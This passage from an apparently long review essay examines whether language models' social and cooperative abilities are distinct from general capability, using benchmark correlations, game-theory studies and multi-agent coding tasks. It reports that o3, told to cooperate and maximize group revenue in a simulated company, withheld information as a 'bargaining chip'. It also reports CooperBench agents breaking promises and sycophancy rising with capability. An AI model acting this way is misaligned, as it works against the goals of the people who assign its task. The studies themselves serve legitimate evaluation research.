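4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by the benchmark in question, and correlate the two rankings.

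The first principal component approximates the general factor. Unlike a factor from factor analysis, it includes some of the variance specific to each test, but the two usually look similar when one factor is this dominant.

Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. They counted correlations below 0.40 as low. Their general benchmarks correlated 0.675 with one another on average.

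| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing what is morally relevant in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user favors | −0.67 |

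ETHICS measures what a model can recognize, whereas the last two benchmarks measure what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues draw this distinction between knowledge and propensity, but warn against relying on it without measurement. The distinction closely matches the one between should-do and would-do questions in tests for people.

They also treat negative correlations as low, which makes sense if the worry is that developers will pass off capability as safety. But a correlation of −0.67 is as strong as the average correlation between two general benchmarks. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so knowing a model's capability helps a lot in predicting its sycophancy. The correlation would have to be close to zero for the two to be unrelated.

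The study included no tests of emotional or social skill, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. Its method can also be applied to social benchmarks, but researchers would need to check whether different social benchmarks still correlate with each other after removing capability. Suppose two of them each correlate 0.90 with the capabilities score. If capability is all they share, they should correlate 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, with each other. If they actually correlate 0.85, their correlation after removing capability is (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.21.

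With 26 models, a correlation of 0.21 has a margin of error of about 0.4. A researcher would need roughly 175 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Even then, controlling for an imprecise capabilities score would leave some general capability in the remaining variation in social test scores, where it would look like a social factor. Westfall and Yarkoni described the same error in studies of people.

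### Larger batteries and the question of size

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarizes several studies that extracted the general factor from larger tables of scores. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests taken by 591 models. The general factor correlated about 0.6 with model size, measured by the number of parameters, or adjustable values. Researchers disagree about how many further factors there are. One study found three factors in 29 models and another found eight in 60, partly because they used different rules for when to stop extracting factors. The number of abilities in Guilford's work also depended partly on the analyst's choices.

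Kearns (2025) argues in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of one leaderboard, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score predicted by the model's size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains a good part of the agreement but not all of it. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with allowance for measurement error. This fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor.

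Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure something separate from what other benchmarks measure. Zhu took the data from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, and the main analysis used the 96 model configurations (a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks concerned professional work. None concerned social skill, but the same procedure would work for social benchmarks. Zhu used two tests and fixed the criteria in advance.

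The structural test checked whether the four benchmarks formed their own factor once the effect of release date was removed. They did not, because the standard rule found only one factor in the whole table. The predictive test hid one professional benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically reliable, so the predictive test found something the structural test had missed.

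Zhu attributes the disagreement to the two tests' different standards. A new factor has to stand out from what random data would produce, which is hard with 96 rows, while a small gain in prediction is easier to detect. Zhu recommends that anyone introducing a benchmark run both tests.

The predictive result is weak evidence for a separate professional ability. Three factors also improved prediction of the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the gain isn't specific to professional work. The advantage also disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse. A social benchmark that passed only the predictive test would, like an emotional intelligence test with a small gain in R², improve prediction without showing why.

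Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that performance across many tasks is worth measuring but gives no reason to believe in a real property called intelligence behind it. They point out that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't track users' preferences in Chatbot Arena. Their position resembles Horn's view of g. With models, as with people, researchers can check a social benchmark against the common factor without deciding whether anything real produces that factor.

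### How correlations across models differ from correlations across people

Language models are much less independent of one another than the people psychologists usually test, who grew up separately. Of the 16 models behind EQ-Bench's correlation of 0.97 with MMLU, three were different sizes of Llama 2, a fourth was a fine-tuned Llama 2, three were versions of Vicuna and three came from OpenAI. Related models share training data and methods, so each adds less information than an independent model would. A correlation of 0.50 across 26 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.74. If the 26 models carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval widens to about −0.19 to 0.86.

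The results also depend on whether each row of data represents a configuration or a base model. In Zhu's data, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation with one row per configuration and 90.2% with one row per base model.

Models also differ from one another far more than the people in a typical study do. The 16 models' MMLU scores ranged from 27% to 86%. MMLU's correlation with EQ-Bench is 0.97 across all 16 models but 0.84 among the ten that scored between 50% and 71% on MMLU. The correlation weakens because the scores span a narrower range, just as IQ correlates less with job performance among employees who were selected by IQ. A buyer choosing between similar models should therefore expect emotional and general scores to agree less than they do across all 16.

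Scores also rise together over time. Vocabulary and shoe size correlate strongly across children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age, so psychologists compare children of the same age. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true change could be zero. The adjustment may also remove too much, because newer models really are better. Zhu suggests comparing models released at about the same time, though that leaves fewer models to compare.

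Models may also have seen the test questions in their training data, and Kearns warns that memorizing them can lead to unrealistically high scores. Psychologists have published many of their tests and scoring methods, and Paech released the EQ-Bench questions. In NICE, the models scored highest on using emotions, at 96%, and NICE's developers had adapted all 12 of those questions from existing material. That doesn't prove memorization, but new questions would be a fairer test. Memorization can also look like a separate ability, because a model that has seen a social test will do better on it than its general capability predicts.

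Language models differ from people most in why their scores vary. Developers choose a model's size, data and training, whereas no single design parameter explains why some people score higher than others. The correlation between models' social and general scores therefore partly reflects which abilities developers have chosen to improve together. It could change within a year if several developers began training specifically for social skill.

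Schneider, Mayer and Newman proposed a training experiment that is very hard to do with people. A developer could run a version of it on language models by training copies of one model on social material and checking whether their general scores changed too.

Paech suggested that training a model for role-play might raise its emotional intelligence, and Paech's scores allow a rough test of this. SynthIA is a version of Llama 2 that its developer trained for role-play. Version 1.5 scored 54.8 on EQ-Bench, above the 51.6 of Meta's own chat version of the same size. The earlier version 1.2b scored 50.0, below Meta's model, although it scored higher on MMLU (70% against 63%). The EQ-Bench differences are only slightly larger than the usual variation between runs, so they don't show that role-play training changed emotional scores separately from general ones.

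## Language models cooperating in games and shared tasks

A written test can show whether a language model knows how to settle a dispute at work, but not whether several copies of the model will share information and keep agreements when they work together. Researchers have therefore begun to score models in games and joint tasks. Two studies from 2026 conclude that general capability is a poor predictor of the results.

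### Definitions based on performance among other agents

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, point out that tests of social intelligence rarely do what the definitions suggest, which is to put someone among other people and see how well they deal with them. They define social intelligence as an agent's expected performance in a set of environments that contain other agents. An environment can be a simple game or a soccer match, and performance is the reward the agent earns:

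social intelligence = Σ (weight of environment × weight of role × weight of partners × average reward)

The sum covers every environment, every role the agent could have in it and every group of other agents it could meet there. Being generous or outgoing counts only if it leads to better results, so the definition separates social intelligence from sociability.

The score depends heavily on the choice of partners. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 with fair partners and 0.1 with partners who exploit it, while agent B earns 0.6 and 0.5. If both kinds of partner have equal weight, B averages 0.55 and A averages 0.50. If 80% of partners are fair, A averages 0.74 and B averages 0.58.

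Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also ask how such a test could avoid measuring general intelligence. They require that an agent act differently when its partners change, and that its rewards depend on who those partners are. They would also leave out problems that general intelligence alone can solve. If two agents each solve their own maze and both receive the average of their rewards, the test fails the first requirement, because neither agent affects what the other does. Even a test that meets all these conditions might rank agents exactly as an IQ test would, so researchers still need the correlations that Campbell and Fiske asked for.

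Hernández-Orallo later worked on the Concordia contest, a competition for language-model agents at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They start from a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Cooperative intelligence is then the ability to achieve mutual gains, which leave everyone involved better off, in a wide range of environments and with a wide range of partners. They cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, for the variety of partners, incentives and roles that a test needs.

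### Payoffs as an answer key

Scoring a game by its payoffs avoids a problem with the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, which scores answers by how well they agree with a consensus or a panel of experts. A negotiator who gets a better deal by noticing anger that most people miss earns more points, even if the consensus or the experts would have missed it too.

But researchers still have to decide whose payoff counts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The table shows ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

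| Strategy against tit-for-tat | Own points | Opponent's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 | 27 | 59 |
| Always defect | 14 | 9 | 23 |

The second strategy is the most intelligent if we measure the agent's own reward, but the first is if we measure the total reward. The payoffs also don't show whether an agent earned its points honestly or how fairly it divided the gains.

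Smith and colleagues avoid adding up different players' welfare, a step that raises old problems in economics. Instead, the designers decide beforehand which strategies in each game are cooperative, and the score depends on the proportion of players who jointly follow them. The score therefore again depends partly on the designers' judgment, as in the George Washington test, although here the game's rules ensure that players benefit from cooperating.

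### The Concordia contest

In the contest, 25 teams submitted agents that had to handle unfamiliar situations and partners described in text. In some scenarios, most players were copies of the submitted agent and a few followed a strategy written by the organizers, which tested whether the agent's cooperation was stable. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' customs. The organizers also labeled each of the five settings with the skills they thought it required. The table leaves out labels that are not clearly social, such as calculation.

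| Setting | Situation | Social skills assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behavior |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different tastes choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion |
| Haggling | Merchants negotiate prices | Negotiation |
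| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike or keep earning wages | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behavior |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst to the best possible result. Only five agents did significantly better than the organizers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or another of the social skills in the table. Smith and colleagues say that one would expect these lower scores if the contest measures those skills.

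The evidence for that is weak because the labels apply to whole settings. Only Pub Coordination has the coordination label, so the label's effect can't be separated from anything else that makes choosing a pub hard for a language model. Every setting except Haggling has the persuasion label. Some participants also reported much higher scores in the development phase than on the final scenarios, so their agents may have adapted too closely to the practice material.

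The contest could not show whether cooperative intelligence is separate from general capability, because every agent ran on the same model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Participants wrote only the surrounding code, such as memory and instructions. Using one model made the contest fair, and differences in score had to come from something other than the model. But researchers could not measure how strongly general capability relates to the score, just as they could not measure the effect of IQ by testing only people with the same IQ.

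### Sharing information at no cost

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) compares different models in a simulated company. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, and each agent starts with its own share. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent loses nothing by helping a colleague, because it keeps a copy of any piece it sends and its own revenue depends only on the tasks it submits. All ten are instructed to maximize total revenue and cooperate.

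Under the best policy, each agent asks for everything it needs, sends whatever others ask for, and submits tasks as soon as they are complete. An agent requests information in one round and can submit the task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in ten two-round cycles. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks.

The researchers then ran two more versions. In the first, the system automatically requested everything the agents needed, so the agents mainly had to answer requests, and low scores should show a failure to help. In the second, the system answered all requests truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit, and low scores should show a lack of competence. The figures are percentages of the 204 tasks.

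| Model | Ordinary version | Requests automated (helping) | Answers automated (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the optimum in the ordinary version, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When answers were automated, o3 finished nearly all the tasks, so it understood the work. Its written reasoning suggests that it withheld information deliberately. A keyword search found language about withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of its notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game had no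 trading.

The evidence against o3-mini is much weaker. It scored 17% on helping and 92% on competence, but only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, and in ordinary runs it answered about 95% of requests (another table gives about 71% for the same runs). It also did far worse when requests were automated, which is odd if automation only removes work. The agents still had to submit their own tasks in this version, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of those it could have, compared with 95% in ordinary runs, possibly because the many automatic requests distracted it. The "helping" score therefore also partly reflects competence.

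Across the eight models, the helping and competence columns correlate at −0.17, which suggests that the total depends on two quite different things. With so few models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.60.

### What eight models can show

Yadav and colleagues measured capability by models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. These ratings correlated 0.16 with the number of tasks completed in the ordinary version. They conclude that capability does not predict cooperation.

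Eight models are too few to support that conclusion. Fisher's transformation puts correlations on a scale where the error is roughly the same at every value. It turns 0.16 into 0.161, with a standard error of 1/√(8 − 3), or 0.447. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.61 to 0.78. The true correlation could therefore be strongly negative, or higher than the average of 0.675 that Ren and colleagues found between general benchmarks.

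With eight models, a correlation must exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.40. If the estimate stayed at 0.16, ruling out a true value above 0.40 would take about 59 independent models. Four of the eight models come from OpenAI and two from Google, so they are not fully independent. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of capability, which tends to lower the correlation.

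The individual results are more convincing than the correlation. Each score is an average of five runs, and the gap between o3 and o3-mini is far too large to be due to chance. This gap shows that a stronger model can do worse than a weaker one, but not how often that happens.

### Cooperation rates in 25 models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from economics and game theory. The models scored similarly on coordination (0.62 to 0.85) and on strategic depth, which measures how many steps ahead a player reasons. But their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

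| Developer | Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions | 39–40% |
| Anthropic | Four Claude Sonnet and Opus models | 69–72% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash and 3 Pro | 56–57% |

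Affonso reports that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning capability or generation does. The table also contains the best evidence in these studies that cooperation can rise with capability. Anthropic's larger models cooperate much more than its small ones, and GPT-5.4 cooperates much more than GPT-5 Mini.

But the larger and smaller models did not face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials per combination. Nine frontier models, including all four from the Sonnet and Opus lines and GPT-5.4, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. Many models respond to what their opponent does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate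 about 71% of the time against opponents that cooperated in 75% of rounds, and about 40% of the time against opponents that cooperated in 40% of rounds. Affonso found that the Haiku models also cooperated about 40% of the time, so the difference between Anthropic's small and large models could come entirely from their opponents.

This doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. Cooperation rates therefore do vary widely between models, but the exact size of the range is uncertain.

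A company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from about 50% to 94% of choices. That is less than double, but Affonso writes that the new model would defect 33 times more often. The 33 comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

The models' similar scores on coordination and strategy are also less informative than they seem, because the games may be too easy or too crude to measure the differences between models. The 25 models range from small, cheap ones to the most capable of early 2026, so a good test of strategic reasoning should separate them.

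### An ability or a trained disposition

A higher cooperation rate doesn't necessarily mean greater ability, because cooperating is not always the right choice. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices up to the ninth round of ten and never in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. That strategy earned 32 points against tit-for-tat in the earlier example. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, which would usually earn slightly less. It may have been more generous, or it may not have reasoned about the end of the game, and Affonso acknowledges that the data can't rule out the second explanation.

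Cooperation rates resemble scores on the questionnaires that psychologists used to measure trait emotional intelligence, which hardly correlated with IQ because they measured typical behavior and personality. A model's cooperation rate may likewise be largely independent of its capability because its developer trained it to behave in a certain way. Affonso suspects that differences in training explain why cooperation rates cluster by developer, but can't prove it from observing finished models. The changes between generations fit this explanation. Cooperation rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash models and fell from 50% to 6% in OpenAI's Mini models, although both companies' models became more capable.

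Experiments by Yadav and colleagues support the same reading. They tried three small changes: spelling out the best policy in the instructions, paying the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared, and hiding the other agents' revenues. The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, and spelling out the policy raised GPT-5-mini's from 79 to 157, so both models could evidently do much better than they usually did. With the change that helped each model most, five of the eight finished between 65% and 82% of the possible tasks, compared with 39% to 79% for the same five without help.

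Yadav and colleagues interpret these results differently, arguing that clear instructions help models that lack competence, while a bonus helps models that are unwilling to cooperate. But GPT-5-mini, which they classify as unwilling, gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. The instructions tell the agents to send information when asked, so they may change a model's willingness as well as its understanding.

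Some failures to cooperate are more than harmless differences in character, though. Yadav and colleagues told the agents to maximize the group's revenue, so o3 did badly at its assigned task. An employer would have reason to care about that whether the cause was a lack of ability or a habit, but the failure isn't evidence of a separate intelligence.

If a general ability to cooperate exists, models that cooperate in one kind of test should also do so in others. Four models appear in both studies. GPT-5-mini scored 19% on helping in the simulated company and had a cooperation rate of 6% in Affonso's games. The corresponding figures were 30% and 39% for GPT-4.1-mini, and 86% and 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on helping and cooperated at a steady, middling rate in the games. GPT-5-mini ranked last in both studies, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked above GPT-4.1-mini on helping and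 below it in the games. Four models are too few to show whether a general ability to cooperate exists.

Affonso's data contain little sign of a general factor either. In an analysis of 25 models' behavior across the games, the first component accounted for 24.8% of the variation and the second for 10.1%, whereas the first component of Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks accounted for 70.8%. Affonso interprets the two components from the games as social behavior and strategic competence, but elsewhere calls the first "overall behavioural intensity", so it isn't clear what either measures.

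### Two programmers instead of one

Games with simple payoffs are very different from most real work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation on programming. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same program. The features are compatible, but they usually affect the same parts of the code, so the agents have to agree on who changes what. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run human-written tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

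Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as one agent working alone. Across the five models tested, pairs did 30% worse on average. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The comparison with solo work resembles Weidmann and Deming's method for human teams, which subtracts what people can do alone from how the team performs. But the need to cooperate isn't the only difference between the conditions, because the single agent sees both features and all the code, while each member of a pair sees only its own feature and its own copy. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams, unlike agents, usually do better than individuals, but they did not test human pairs on these tasks. People who could not see each other's code might also do worse in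 pairs.

The gap is also a poor measure of social skill because it depends on general capability. A model that solves 5% of the tasks alone can lose at most 5 percentage points by working in a pair, while one that solves 50% can lose up to 50. The weaker Qwen models had smaller gaps, but that doesn't mean they cooperate better. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, probably because models tend to succeed on very easy tasks and fail on very hard ones whether they work alone or in pairs.

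The details of the failures are more useful. The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. These reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes but did not significantly increase success. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit and never discussed the values their code should use. The researchers also read the records of 50 failed attempts and looked for the main cause:

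- In 42%, one agent ignored what the other had clearly said it was doing.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange information, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

Each of these would count as a social failure in a person. But an agent may make the same mistakes because it loses track of a long record of messages and edits, and a more capable model would then make fewer of them without any social training. With only five models, CooperBench can't show whether the mistakes come from poor social skills or from losing track of the record.

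The newest models in these studies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026. Cooperation changed so much between model generations that the figures are a poor guide to newer models.

### People who work well with an AI

Researchers have also tried to separate people's skill at working alone from their skill at working with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, a study in which Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann used item response theory. This method estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

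In a simple model of this kind, the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty. If a person's ability is one unit below the difficulty, the chance is about 27%. Suppose two people start at that level, and working with an AI raises one person's ability by 1.5 units and the other's by 0.5. Their chances rise to 62% and 38%. If the same person gains more on many different questions, it makes sense to estimate a separate collaborative ability for each person.

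Riedl and Weidmann found that a statistical model with two abilities, solo and collaborative, predicted the answers better than a model with one. The advantage was about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. People who were better at theory of mind, the skill of working out what others believe and want, had higher collaborative ability but not higher solo ability.

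People who gained a lot on questions the AI can solve by itself also tended to gain a lot on questions it can't, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96). This is evidence against the simpler explanation that some people just copy the AI's answers more often, since copying would help only on the questions the AI can solve.

This is better evidence for a distinct skill than the studies of models offer, because the analysis includes people's solo performance and the same people answer many questions. Still, two abilities can be statistically distinct but closely related, as some were in the studies by Day and her colleagues. Collaborative ability may also partly reflect practice with chatbots, which is hardly social intelligence, though the link with theory of mind suggests that it is more than that.

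The study measures differences between people, so it doesn't show which AI is the better partner. Researchers could test this by pairing the same people with several AI models in random order and estimating each model's contribution. Weidmann and Deming used a similar method to estimate people's contributions, moving them between teams.
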